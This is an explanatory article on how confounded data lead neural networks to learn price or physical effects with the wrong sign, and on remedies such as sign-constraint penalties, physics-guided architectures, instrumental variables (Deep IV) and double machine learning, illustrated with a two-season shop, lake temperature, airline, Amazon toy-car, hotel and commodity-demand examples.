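# Building physical and economic laws into neural networks so that they do not learn effects with the wrong sign

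## How a network that predicts well can learn an effect backwards

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in some quantities, such as the price of a product and the time of year, and estimates another, such as the number of units a shop will sell. A training procedure, rather than a person, finds the relation between them by adjusting the weights until the estimates come close to a set of recorded examples.

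This flexibility means that a network can match its examples closely and still contradict long-established knowledge, such as that customers buy less of a product when its price goes up or that energy does not appear from nowhere. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build known laws into networks that also learn from data. The idea is older than modern networks. Weather forecasters have combined physical models with measurements since the 1950s, according to *Informed Machine Learning* (von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues, 2019), which uses that term for learning from data together with knowledge that exists separately from the data. In the sciences, the same approach is called "physics-guided" or "physics-informed" machine learning, among other names. *Knowledge-guided Machine Learning* (Karpatne, Jia and Kumar, 2024) surveys this work.

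A wrong-sign effect is a learned response that runs opposite to the known one. The usual example is a network that predicts higher sales when only the price rises. Getting the sign right, getting the size right and predicting well in conditions unlike the training data are separate problems, and a method can solve one without solving the others. Economists usually state the size of a price effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity sold for a one per cent change in price, which is normally negative for a product's own price.

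### What training on prediction error does

Training begins with arbitrary weights. The network produces an estimate for every recorded example, and a formula called the loss combines the errors into one number, often the average of their squares. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this step many times. Because a network can memorise the examples it is trained on, developers keep some out of training and judge the network by its error on those.

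This procedure uses any regularity that lowers the error, whether or not it reflects a cause. Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, gives the example of a hotel chain that estimates how full its rivals are from the prices they post online. This works because hotels raise their prices as they fill up, so high prices predict high occupancy. But if the chain used the same pattern to predict the effect of raising all its own prices by 5 per cent, it would wrongly conclude that its occupancy would rise.

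*The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2016) distinguishes two quantities. E[Y | Z = z] is average demand on the occasions when the seller charged z, and E[Y(z)] is average demand if the seller charged z on every occasion, regardless of other conditions. A network trained on sales records estimates E[Y | Z = z], but a person choosing a price needs E[Y(z)]. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) classes "What happens if we double the price?" as a question about intervention, which sales data alone cannot answer unless the seller can reproduce the market conditions under which the price reached that level before.

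### Two seasons, two prices

A small example shows how the two quantities come apart. Suppose a shop's weekly sales follow the rule

q = 100 − 2p + 50s

where q is the number of units sold, p is the price, and s is 1 in high season and 0 in low season. Each extra unit of price costs the shop two sales. High season adds 50 sales at any price. The shopkeeper knows that high season is busy, so she charges 30 then and 20 the rest of the time. In low season she sells 100 − 40 = 60 units, and in high season 100 − 60 + 50 = 90. However many years she keeps records, they contain only two kinds of week: 60 units at a price of 20, and 90 units at a price of 30.

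An analyst now fits a straight line to price and sales, which amounts to training the smallest possible network. The line q = 3p passes through both points, so its loss is zero and no larger network can fit them better. But its slope is +3, while the true effect is −2. The season is a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two can correlate even if one doesn't cause the other.

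Acting on this line would cost the shopkeeper money. Revenue is price times quantity, so the line predicts revenue of 3p², which grows without limit as the price rises. If she tried a price of 40 in low season, the line would predict 120 sales, but she would make 20, and her weekly revenue would fall from 1,200 to 800.

Checking the line on held-out weeks would not reveal the problem, because those weeks have the same two prices and the line fits them perfectly too. The correct formula does worse on this check. If half the weeks are high season and someone sets the price at p regardless of season, average demand is 125 − 2p. This gives 85 units at a price of 20 and 65 at a price of 30, missing the recorded sales by 25 units each time. Athey explains that, in general, when price and quantity rise together in the data, a model with the true causal effect will fit a test set drawn from the same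 data less well. Ebbes, Papies and van Heerde, in *The sense and non-sense of holdout sample validation*, conclude that the standard statistical correction for confounded prices also does worse than the uncorrected estimate when the held-out sample resembles the original one. They advise validating on a sample in which price does not depend on hidden demand.

Real sales records are rarely this clean, but the mechanism is common. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains that confounding can lead an analyst to see no link between price and sales, or a slightly positive one. Pooling records from many shops may not help, because past prices can carry information about hidden demand. *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning* (2026) warns that a single predictor trained across stores or products may then fail to learn how sales respond to price.

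Confounding can exaggerate an effect without flipping its sign. Bertsimas and Kallus describe shops that advertise a product and discount it at the same time, so the learned effect of the price cut includes sales that the advertising produced. A negative price response therefore does not prove that a network has avoided confounding.

### What a sign constraint repairs

The obvious remedy is a sign constraint, which requires the output only to fall, or only to rise, as one input rises. Here it forbids any line with a positive slope. For any slope b, the best line passes through the average point, 75 sales at a price of 25, and misses each recorded point by 15 − 5b units. The miss grows as b falls below 3, from 0 at b = 3 to 15 at b = 0 and 25 at b = −2, so the best permitted line is the flat one, q = 75.

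The predicted response is no longer positive, but it is zero, which is still far from −2. It is also no better as a guide to pricing, because if the network predicts sales of 75 units at any price, predicted revenue still grows without limit as the price rises. The fit stops at zero, the edge of the permitted region, because a positive response would still match the data better.

Suppose next that the shopkeeper records the season, and the analyst fits q = a + bp + cs. The two kinds of week give two equations, a + 20b = 60 and a + 30b + c = 90, for three unknowns. Subtracting one from the other leaves

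10b + c = 30.

Every pair (b, c) on this line reproduces the records perfectly. The line includes the true pair, b = −2 and c = 50, as well as b = 3 with c = 0 and b = −5 with c = 80. A sign constraint removes the pairs with positive b and leaves infinitely many others.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, separate these two situations. Without the season, the failure is structural because the best predictor has the wrong sign, so any correction reduces accuracy. With the season recorded, the problem is underspecified because many predictors tie for best and the loss does not distinguish them. A constraint then does not reduce ordinary accuracy. The flat line without the season misses by 15 units, whereas b = 0 with c = 30 fits exactly.

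When several models predict equally well, details of training that have nothing to do with customers determine which one is learned. Gradient descent on this linear model, started with all weights at zero, ends at the perfect fit with the smallest weights. With price in its original units, that fit has b ≈ 2.99 and c ≈ 0.06, almost exactly the backwards line, even though the data include the season. Analysts often rescale their inputs to similar ranges first. Gradient descent then attributes half of the 30-unit gap between the seasons to each input, which gives b = 1.5 and c = 15.

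The same thing happens in larger problems. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from a textbook model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the length of infectiousness D. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the data determine only that difference. Two pairs of values that fitted the early cases equally well predicted peak infections orders of magnitude apart, and the starting value of D determined which pair training produced. They also built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data, each using different representatives of groups of highly correlated genetic variants. All performed similarly on British patients, but their ranking there was only weakly related to their ranking on non-British patients (rank correlation 0.135).

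### Identification

The shopkeeper can answer her question with one more week of data. Suppose she charges 18 in a low-season week and sells 64 units. Lowering the price by 2 raised sales by 4, so b = −2, which gives c = 50 and a = 100.

The extra week at a price of 18 was enough to identify b. Athey considers a quantity identified if an analyst could eventually learn it with infinite data of the same structure. Bertsimas and Kallus formally define a quantity as identifiable if any two models that imply the same distribution of observed data also give that quantity the same value. In the shop, the models (b = 3, c = 0) and (b = −2, c = 50) imply identical records at the old prices but have different values of b, so a thousand more weeks at those prices would leave b unidentified.

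It was enough only under certain assumptions. The example has no random variation, but real sales do, so a real shop would need many such weeks. The rule also has to assume that price affects sales the same way in both seasons, because nobody tried a new price in high season. And the shopkeeper must have chosen 18 for a reason unrelated to demand that week. If she had cut the price because a rival was holding a sale, the rival's sale would be a new confounder. Athey notes that such assumptions generally can't be tested from the data themselves, so an analyst has to defend them on other grounds.

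A model can have the right sign even when the data do not identify the size of the effect, as an invented example from Bertsimas and Kallus shows. A campus shop buys hoodies at $19 and has sold them at either $20 or $28. Two consultants, Alice and Bob, each build a demand model that reproduces the sales records exactly. In both models, demand falls as price rises, so a sign constraint cannot choose between them. Alice's model puts expected daily profit at $1.11 with a price of $20 and $1.00 with a price of $28, so she recommends $20. Bob's puts it at $1.07 and $1.36, so he recommends $28. Bertsimas and Kallus then suppose that the shop also recorded which days had a major home game, that it cut prices more often on those days, and that nothing else influenced both price and demand. Under these assumptions, only Bob's model is consistent with the records.

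The financial effect of this varies. Bertsimas and Kallus tested the purely predictive approach on online car-loan data, treating the interest rate as the price. In some customer groups, they could not distinguish its profits from the best achievable. In others it earned detectably less, and a method that adjusted for the recorded confounders recovered between 36 and 70 per cent of the lost profit. They assumed that the data included every factor that influenced both the rates and the borrowers' decisions.

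Sellers could identify price effects by varying prices at random, but Wang and Huang (2022) point out in *Scalable Nonparametric Price Elasticity Estimation* that such experiments are rarely available at scale. Economists often rely instead on instruments, which are outside influences, such as input costs, that move the price without shifting demand. Neither method comes from a known law. A law narrows the set of candidate models before or during training, whereas identification depends on what varied in the data.

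### Four places where a law can enter

The simplest method is to add a penalty to the loss that grows when the network breaks the law. This is a soft constraint, because it discourages violations without ruling them out. In the shop example without the season, the analyst could add λb² to the loss whenever the slope b is positive, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope that minimizes the loss is then 75 / (25 + λ). It falls from 3 with no penalty to 1.5 at λ = 25 and 0.3 at λ = 225, but it stays above zero however large λ becomes.

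*Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)* (Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues, 2017) adds a penalty to the training of a network that estimates the temperature of lake water at each depth. Denser water sinks, so density should never fall with depth. A known formula converts temperature to density, and the penalty is the average amount by which predicted density falls from one depth to the next. Computing it requires no temperature measurements, so the network for Lake Mille Lacs in Minnesota was trained on 3,000 measured temperatures and checked against the law at nearly 300,000 points without any. When the law is a differential equation, a network trained with this kind of penalty is called a physics-informed neural network. Karpatne, Jia and Kumar recommend adjusting the weight on the penalty when the equation is only approximately true, and warn that the penalty and the prediction error can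 pull training in different directions.

A developer can instead build the law into the network's architecture, so that no setting of the weights can break it. This is called a hard constraint. In the shop, the analyst could write the price effect as −eʷ and train w, which makes the effect negative for every value of w. *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty* (Daw, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) does something similar for lakes. Its network works down from the surface, and at each depth it adds an increase that cannot be negative to the density above.

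They then compared it with a plain network and with one trained under a penalty. To gauge uncertainty, they made 100 copies of each trained network, randomly switching off some of the connections in each copy. On Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, the plain network's copies broke the density law 32 per cent of the time, the penalised network's 34 per cent and the hard-wired network's 1 per cent. Switching off connections apparently undid the penalty's effect. Averaged over the copies, all three networks had errors of about 1.6 °C on that lake. On a smaller reservoir in Virginia, the hard-wired network was also more accurate, with an error of 1.88 °C against 2.27 °C for the plain one.

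Knowledge can also be built into a network's inputs. The simplest example is recording the season, which changed the shop's problem from one with a definite wrong answer to one with many answers that fit equally well. Another option is to run an existing scientific model and give its output to the network as an extra input. Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues did this with a standard physical simulation of lakes. They also reported results for the network with the extra input but no penalty, which shows how much each step contributed. On Lake Mendota, the average error was 2.07 °C for the plain network, 1.93 °C with the simulation as an input, and 1.79 °C with the penalty as well. On Mille Lacs, the plain network broke the density law at about 73 per cent of time steps. The extra input reduced the error but left violations at about 72 per cent, and only the penalty brought them close to zero.

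A developer can pre-train a network on simulated data, using a theory to generate artificial examples, and then continue training it on real ones, a step known as fine-tuning. Suppose economic theory suggests that b is about −1.5 and c about 40. The analyst can simulate weeks in which price and season vary independently, as they never do in the real records, and train on those. Fine-tuning on the shop's two kinds of week then has to raise the seasonal gap from the theory's 25 units to the observed 30. With rescaled inputs, it divides the 5-unit increase evenly between price and season, and ends at b = −1.25 and c = 42.5. The sign is right, but the size comes mostly from the theory, so errors in the theory would carry over too. Karpatne, Jia and Kumar give a case from hydrology, where most physical models of streams omit dams and reservoirs, so a network pre-trained on their output starts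 with that bias.

von Rueden and colleagues divide the ground a little differently. They allow for knowledge in the training data, in the set of functions the network can represent, in the learning algorithm, and in the final trained model, where it can serve as a check on the finished product. Developers also combine methods freely, which makes it harder to say which one produced an improvement.

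### New cases and new conditions

An out-of-sample test uses new cases from the same conditions as the training data, such as more low-season weeks at 20 and high-season weeks at 30 for the shop. An out-of-distribution test uses different conditions, such as a low-season week at 40. Changing a price usually creates such conditions. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) states more generally that interventions typically shift the distribution of the data and so invalidate the standard way of training and testing a model.

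A law might be expected to help most where there are no measurements, because it still applies there. "Demand does not rise with price", for example, applies at every price, including those nobody has charged. A penalty for breaking this law can therefore constrain a network's predictions at a price of 40 even when the records stop at 30. How much it helps depends on how tightly the law restricts those predictions. The table shows the sales that each version of the shop's model predicts for a low-season week at a price of 40, when the true figure is 20.

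| Model | Price effect b | Error at the usual prices | Predicted sales at 40, low season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only | +3 | 0 | 120 |
| Price only, sign constraint | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| Season recorded, inputs rescaled | +1.5 | 0 | 90 |
| Season recorded, sign constraint | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Season recorded, pre-trained on a theory | −1.25 | 0 | 35 |
| Season recorded, plus the week at 18 | −2 | 0 | 20 |

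The sign constraint improves the prediction both with and without the season, but a large error remains in both cases. The other theory does better because it gives the effect's rough size as well as its direction.

There is some evidence of this benefit outside toy examples. The 2017 lake network was tested on a block of years from the middle of the record, with training data on both sides, which is closer to an out-of-sample test than to a test in a new climate. Karpatne, Jia and Kumar report a harder test, in which Read and colleagues ran a later lake network on years and seasons with weather very different from the training data. The later network clearly beat both an ordinary network and the physical simulation. It combined a penalty for violating energy conservation with pre-training on simulated lakes, and the survey *Integrating Scientific Knowledge with Machine Learning for Engineering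 and Environmental Systems* (2020) credits the two together.

Ordinary validation cannot choose between the five models in the table that have zero error. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) reaches the same conclusion using networks deliberately trained to match one another on familiar data and differ elsewhere. Without further assumptions, accuracy on familiar data is not a reliable way to pick a model for unfamiliar data. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which use inputs designed to expose a particular behaviour. For the shop, the analyst can raise the price in the model's input, hold the season fixed, and see which way predicted sales move. This catches a wrong sign without new sales data. Distinguishing a price effect of −1.25 from one of −2 requires a week of sales at a price the shop has not charged before in that season.

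## Airline tickets, hotel rooms and toy cars: recovering the price effect from the data

The main alternative to imposing a law is to look for price changes that demand did not cause. If a fare rises because fuel became more expensive, or a room rate changes a day late because the hotel manager was busy, the analyst can attribute the change in sales to the price. Economists have used this idea since at least 1928, when Philip Wright applied it in a book on tariffs. More recent work applies it using neural networks and other flexible prediction methods.

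### A hidden conference and the price of fuel

*Deep IV* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2017) describes an airline that wants to set fares using its past sales. Holidays fill its planes and push up its fares, much as high season did in the two-season shop, and the airline can include them in its model. But a large conference that the airline doesn't know about may also fill its planes and push up its fares in an ordinary week. A network that accounts for every holiday could still learn that higher fares attract passengers.

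They write sales as y = g(p, x) + e, where p is the fare, x stands for recorded features such as holidays, and e collects the hidden influences, such as conferences. An ordinary network estimates average sales at each fare. When it compares a fare of p₀ with a higher fare of p₁, the predicted change in sales is

[g(p₁, x) − g(p₀, x)] + [E(e | p₁, x) − E(e | p₀, x)].

The first bracket is the true effect of the fare. The second is the difference in hidden demand between flights sold at one fare and flights sold at the other. Suppose that raising a fare by 50 loses 10 passengers, but that flights at the higher fare usually had 15 more conference-goers. The network then predicts a gain of 5. With only 6 more conference-goers, it predicts a loss of 4, which has the right sign but is less than half the true loss.

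An instrument solves this problem if it moves the price, affects sales only through the price, and has no connection with hidden demand. Hartford and colleagues propose the cost of fuel. Suppose that when fuel costs rise by one unit, fares rise by 5 on average and flights lose 10 passengers. Conferences are as likely when fuel is expensive as when it is cheap, so their effect averages out, and each extra unit on the fare must reduce sales by two passengers. With several recorded features, the usual method is two-stage least squares. The analyst fits a linear formula that predicts the fare from fuel cost and the features, then a second linear formula that predicts sales from the predicted fare. The method assumes that all customers are equally sensitive to price.

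Deep IV replaces the two formulas with two neural networks. The first takes the fuel cost z and the features x, and estimates how likely each possible fare is, as a mixture of bell curves. The second network, h, estimates sales at any given fare. For each recorded flight t, training reduces the squared difference between actual sales and the average of h over the fares that the first network considers likely:

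(yₜ − ∫ h(p, xₜ) dF(p | xₜ, zₜ))².

The computer approximates this average by drawing fares at random from the first network's distribution. The second stage never uses the fare the airline actually charged. A conference can raise the actual fare, but it can't change the range of fares typical for that fuel cost and time of year, so the fares used in the second stage are not linked to hidden demand.

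Each stage has its own loss, and the developer can check both on held-out data. In the two-season shop, held-out weeks favoured the backwards line. Here the second-stage loss measures how well the network predicts sales using fares predicted from fuel cost, so it favours the correct price effect. The checks also catch two failures. If the first network memorised its examples, it would assign each flight its actual fare, and the second stage would become ordinary prediction again. If fuel costs had no influence on fares, the best second-stage network on held-out data would be flat, predicting no price effect. Hartford and colleagues caution that the losses can only be used to compare models and don't show how far the best one is from the truth.

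### What the simulated airline showed

Nobody knows the true price effect in real sales data, so Hartford and colleagues built an artificial market with seven customer types, numbered s = 1 to 7, and a time of year t that runs from 0 to 10:

y = 100 + (10 + p)sψ(t) − 2p + e

p = 25 + (z + 3)ψ(t) + v

ψ is a wavy function of time, and v is a random shock to the fare. The parameter ρ controls how strongly v is correlated with the hidden demand e. Raising the fare by one unit changes sales by sψ(t) − 2, which is negative for every customer type at every time of year. At t = 5, for example, ψ is −1, so the effect is −3 for the least sensitive customers and −9 for the most sensitive. Oddly, ψ is negative for almost the whole year, so higher fuel costs usually lower the simulated fare. This is not a problem, because the method only needs fuel costs to change fares.

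The researchers trained each model on between 1,000 and 20,000 examples, repeating this 40 times for each sample size and value of ρ. They then tested the models on a fixed grid of fares set without regard to hidden demand. The ordinary network estimated average sales at the recorded fares well but did a "terrible job" of recovering the true response. More data cannot remove this error, because a larger sample only brings the network closer to the wrong quantity. Weaker hidden demand reduced the error, but even at low values of ρ the ordinary network did far worse than two-stage least squares. Hartford and colleagues attribute this to the test, which includes combinations of fare, season and customer that are rare in the training data, so some of the network's error came from unfamiliar inputs rather than confounding.

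Two-stage least squares accounted for hidden demand, but its error did not shrink as the data grew, because no linear formula with a single price sensitivity can match this market. Deep IV had the lowest error throughout and kept improving as the data grew. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, used slightly different equations and reached a mean squared error of 0.026 with a million observations and a larger network.

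In a harder version of the market, the models received a picture of a handwritten digit in place of the customer type. With 20,000 examples, Deep IV had a mean squared error of 0.32. The same architecture reached 0.20 when it trained on a simulated experiment of the same size with random prices, so even a valid instrument gave less accurate results than an experiment.

The 2017 paper by Hartford and colleagues also includes a test on real data. It estimates how many clicks an advertiser on Microsoft's Bing search engine loses by appearing second instead of first. The instrument was a set of past experiments in which Bing had randomly assigned advertisers and searches to different ranking algorithms. Using more than 20 million observations, an ordinary regression estimated an average drop in clicks of 70 per cent, while Deep IV estimated 12 per cent. Both estimates have the right sign, so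 both would satisfy a sign constraint despite the difference in size. The true figure is unknown, but Deep IV reproduced the broad findings of an earlier study that had needed much more manual work.

The airline simulation has since become a standard test. *Deep IV*'s successors that use it include *Learning Decision Policies with Instrumental Variables through Double Machine Learning* (2024), with strong hidden demand (ρ = 0.9), and *BGM-IV* (2026), which had the lowest average error in all 15 set-ups tested. With 1,000 examples, its error was 58 to 63 per cent below that of the next-best method. The simulation's equations guarantee that fuel cost is a valid instrument, so these comparisons measure how well a method uses one. In a real market, only the first condition can be checked from the data. Hartford and colleagues note that, outside some special cases, analysts have to assume the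 other two. Fuel cost might not meet them if, say, fuel becomes more expensive during economic booms, when more people fly anyway.

### Double machine learning

Without an instrument, an analyst can try to record everything that influences both price and sales. Double machine learning is a way of using such records. It assumes that sales follow

Q = δP + g(S) + ε

where P is the price, S is the set of recorded controls, g is an unknown function of them, and δ is the price effect. The analyst proceeds in three steps.

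1. Train a model to predict the price from the controls alone, and subtract the prediction from the actual price. The remainder is the price residual, P̃ = P − E[P | S].
2. Train a second model to predict sales from the same controls, without the price, and subtract again to get the sales residual, Q̃ = Q − E[Q | S].
3. Fit a straight line that predicts the sales residual from the price residual. Its slope is δ = E[Q̃P̃] / E[P̃²].

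Suppose the models use the season and last month's figures to predict a price of 30 and sales of 90, but the shop charged 32 and sold 86. The residuals are +2 and −4. If the same pattern recurs across many weeks, the slope δ is −2. The analyst calculates each residual with models trained on a different part of the data, because a model that had memorised a week would leave almost no residual for it. Small errors in the two prediction models have little effect on δ, because they enter the formula only as products of two small numbers.

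The method needs the price to vary for reasons outside the controls. In the two-season shop the season fixes the price exactly, so every price residual is zero and the formula gives nothing. It also needs those reasons to be unrelated to demand. If the seller raises prices for a conference that the records omit, the price residual contains part of the conference's effect. The formula then gives

δ + E[εP̃] / E[P̃²]

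and the second term is positive whenever prices rise with hidden demand. Better prediction models don't help, because no model can subtract a variable that it never receives. A large enough second term turns the estimate positive.

### Toy cars on Amazon

Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2024), in *Adventures in Demand Analysis Using AI*, applied this method to 9,613 toy cars sold on Amazon between April and December 2023. Amazon publishes sales ranks but not quantities, so they used the logarithm of the inverse rank, averaged over four-week periods, as a stand-in for sales. They multiplied the effect on rank by about 2 to get an ordinary elasticity, a figure based on earlier research into Amazon's toy sales.

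They also wanted to know whether product descriptions and photographs contain confounders that a table of features misses. A well-made toy may cost more and sell more, and buyers can see its quality in the picture. Language and image models turned each description and photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar products.

| Controls | Effect of log price on sales signal | Approximate demand elasticity |
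|---|---|---|
| Product features and embeddings, no past sales or prices | 0 to −0.2 | 0 to −0.4 |
| Last period's sales and price only | −0.54 | −1.1 |
| Last period's sales and price, product features and embeddings | −0.53 | −1.1 |
| The same, with boosted trees (many small decision trees combined) | −0.54 | −1.1 |

The estimates in the first row have the right sign, but Bach and colleagues consider them implausibly small. They suspect that the controls missed how visible and good each product was. Last period's sales reflect much of both, and adding them along with last period's price moved the estimate to −0.54. Adding the embeddings then changed it by about 0.01.

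The embeddings did help to predict prices. Boosted trees with tabular features explained 20 per cent of the price variation in test data, while a network that also used text and images explained 65 per cent. But no model explained more than about 1 per cent of the changes in price from one period to the next. Once the controls include last period's price, the remaining variation consists mostly of these changes, so the embeddings have little to add. Richer inputs can therefore make predictions much more accurate without correcting the estimated effect, which one well-chosen control can do.

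The embeddings did help to show which toys are most sensitive to price. Estimated effects ranged from about −1.4 to almost zero, which means an elasticity of −2.8 for some products and almost zero for others. Better-selling and more expensive toys were more sensitive. The evidence that the embeddings themselves matter is weaker than this range suggests, since a joint test of their contribution gave a p-value of 0.031 with linear controls and 0.077 with boosted trees.

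Hidden changes in demand remain the main threat to these figures. Bach and colleagues argue that the threat is modest because toy prices are "sticky" and often stay fixed for weeks while sales move. They searched for a credible instrument but found none. In *Adventures in Demand Analysis Using AI*, a later conference talk on the same project, Spindler gives an updated effect of about −0.7 and calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. If one explained 5 per cent of the leftover variation in both price and sales, the true effect could be anywhere between −0.92 and −0.48. It would have to explain about 15 per cent of both for an effect of zero to be possible. That seems a lot next to the 1 per cent of price changes that all the recorded features explained in the earlier data, although those features reveal little about sudden shifts in demand.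 The effect is therefore fairly certain to be negative, but its size is much less certain.

### Hotel managers who update their prices late

In hotel records, as in Athey's example, occupancy and price rise together. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* (*Management Science*) finds usable price variation in managers' habits. Its data cover around 60,000 bookings at nine European hotels over about 14 months. All nine used a company whose algorithm recommends a rate for every room and arrival date, based on bookings, weather, local events and competitors' prices. The company trains its clients to pass on local news.

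Managers followed these recommendations closely but late. Suppose demand rises on Monday, the algorithm recommends a higher rate that evening, and the manager enters it on Wednesday. Demand is already high on Tuesday, before the rate changes, so comparing Tuesday's bookings with Wednesday's gives the effect of the price. The delays seem to depend more on managers' working weeks than on customers. At one hotel, the manager made about half of all updates on Tuesdays and Saturdays and very few on Thursdays and Sundays, while the algorithm spread its changes much more evenly. Prompt updates also earn little for the attention they take. By a rough calculation, the average hotel loses about 40 euros a day if every rate is off by 7 euros.

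To use all the data, the researchers estimated

Q = λ + ηp + Xβ + f(r, X) + ε

where Q records whether a room type was booked on a given day for a given arrival date, p is the actual rate, r is the recommended rate, X holds seasonal and room controls, λ allows for the number of days before arrival, and η is the price effect. The recommended rate stands in for everything the company knows about demand. With its interactions it brings in more than 500 possible controls, too many for a hotel with a few thousand bookings. The researchers therefore used a technique that picks out the controls that best predict the price, then those that best predict bookings, and keeps both sets.

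When the researchers left out the recommended rates, the estimated price effect was often positive or very small, despite many seasonal controls. With the recommendations included, the median hotel lost about 1 per cent of its bookings when it raised its price by 3 euros. A separate test pooled all nine hotels and used only the days when a manager copied a whole week of recommendations at once, comparing bookings just before and just after. The estimated loss was about 1.2 per cent per euro. This is steeper than the median hotel's response, but the test is noisy, and the difference from the estimate for the median room type was not statistically significant. When the researchers repeated the test without requiring the new prices to match the recommendations, the estimate became positive again.

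Standard instruments did badly in the same data. A hotel's costs rarely change from day to day, so the researchers tried using the prices of hotels in other regions as instruments, since these should reflect shared costs. The estimated price effects were mostly positive, probably because hotels in different regions also share demand shocks such as good weather. The method based on delays assumes that a manager who departs from the recommendation does so out of inattention. The researchers say it would fail for a loan officer who overrules a computer's advice because she knows something about the borrower.

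Booking platforms have tried to build the price effect into a neural network. DataFunSummit's *Modeling Price-Demand Relationships for Online Hotel Booking*, a summary of an industry talk, describes two such models. The first, called PEM, assumes a demand function with an explicit elasticity, which the network predicts from competition, timing and other features. In the textbook version, sales equal a baseline multiplied by (p / p₀) raised to the elasticity, where p₀ is a reference price. An elasticity of −1.5 would then turn a 10 per cent price rise into a fall of about 13 per cent in sales. A developer can inspect this single number, whereas an ordinary network spreads the price response over thousands of weights. PEM trains on several related tasks at once because bookings for any one room are scarce. It achieved the best balance of accuracy and pricing measures on two private data sets,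 one from high season and one from low season. But accurate occupancy forecasts do not confirm the elasticity when the hotels set their test prices in the usual way.

The second model, CANDY, treats price as a treatment, as in a medical trial, and occupancy as the outcome. Its designers had to deal with many possible prices, most of them rare in the data, with the bias caused by hotels choosing their own prices, and with the requirement that occupancy not rise with price. DataFunSummit reports, without giving figures, that CANDY did better on causal measures than models based on correlation.

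### When a firm has none of these

Random price experiments would remove most of these difficulties, but Hartford and colleagues explain why an airline would hesitate to run them. The airline would sometimes turn customers away from nearly empty planes by charging too much, and sell seats cheaply on nearly full ones. Passengers might consider random fares unfair, and some would log in from another computer to look for a lower fare.

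The other methods depend on conditions that a firm can't easily create. Using an instrument requires an outside cost that changes often and is unrelated to demand, and the researchers in the toy car and hotel studies did not find a good one. Double machine learning needs records of every important influence on both price and sales. The hotel method needs a log of past recommendations and managers who were slow to act on them. A wholesaler with a few years of weekly prices that mostly followed the season may have none of these.

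A sign constraint requires much less. The firm only has to assume that customers buy less when the price rises, and it can apply that assumption to whatever records it has, though it learns little about the size of the effect.

Firms with good data may also want a sign constraint. Even with the recommended rates included, *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* produced some positive price effects for individual room types, three of them statistically significant. A pricing system that acted on those three estimates would keep raising those rooms' rates.

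## Coal, crude oil, soybeans and iron ore: a penalty when predicted demand rises with price

*PREIG* (Ma, Gao and Tran, 2025) applies a soft version of this constraint to a network that forecasts demand for coal, crude oil, soybeans and iron ore. It adds a penalty to the training loss whenever predicted demand rises with price. The data were about ten years of monthly figures for each commodity, with no experiment or instrumental variable.

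The core of PREIG is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network designed for sequences. It processes the months in order and keeps a memory, a list of numbers that it partly rewrites each month, so each forecast depends on the inputs for that month and all earlier ones. The inputs include the commodity's price, its futures price, the prices of substitutes, shipping rates, inventories, industrial production and past exports.

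### Penalising a slope

The loss has two parts:

L = λ₁ · (1/N) Σ (fₜ − yₜ)² + λ₂ · (1/N) Σ max(0, ∂fₜ/∂pₜ)

Here fₜ is the forecast for month t, yₜ is the recorded figure, pₜ is the price and N is the number of training months. The first part is the usual squared error. The slope ∂fₜ/∂pₜ is how fast the forecast would change if only the price moved. The max function keeps positive slopes and replaces negative ones with zero. If three months have slopes of −4, −1 and +2, the penalty before weighting is (0 + 0 + 2) / 3, or about 0.67.

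Ma and colleagues call this a physics-informed network, although the law here gives only the direction of an effect and is not a differential equation. Before PREIG, *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) had already proposed a loss based on the sign of the derivative at each training example.

The slope can be calculated from the network itself, so nobody has to measure it. A network is a chain of additions, multiplications and a few standard curves, and each step has a known derivative. Automatic differentiation, a standard feature of deep-learning software, multiplies these derivatives together along the chain. Training normally uses it to find how the loss changes with each weight, but it can also find how the forecast changes with an input.

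Gradient descent reduces the penalty by changing the weights, so it requires the derivative of the slope with respect to each weight. A small example is the network f = v · tanh(wp), where tanh is a standard S-shaped curve, p is the price, and v and w are the weights. Its slope with respect to price is vw(1 − tanh²(wp)). With v = 2 and w = 1, the slope at a price of zero is 2, and its derivatives are 1 with respect to v and 2 with respect to w. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 changes v to 1.9 and w to 0.8, which lowers the slope to 1.52. These derivatives are mixed second derivatives, since each comes from differentiating the forecast once by the price and once by a weight. PREIG also computes them by automatic differentiation. Months with a negative slope contribute nothing to this part of the update.

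### What the weight on the penalty does

In the two-season shop, suppose the records omit the season and λ₁ is 1. A line with slope b has a squared error of 25(3 − b)², and the penalty adds λ₂b when b is positive. The best slope is then 3 − λ₂/50, which is 2 at a weight of 50, 1 at 100, and 0 at 150, and it stays at 0 for larger weights. The squared penalty in the earlier version of this example never quite brought the slope to zero, because its gradient shrank with the slope. This penalty has the same gradient at every positive slope, so it can bring the slope to zero, but it cannot push it further to the true effect of −2.

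If the shopkeeper records the season, a slope of zero fits the sales data just as well as a positive one, so even a tiny penalty weight is eventually enough. The weight needed therefore depends on how strongly the data contradict the law, which is hard to know in advance. *DIM* (2025) criticises such penalties because they have no baseline for measuring violations, which makes their scale arbitrary. Its own penalty uses a straight-line trend as the baseline.

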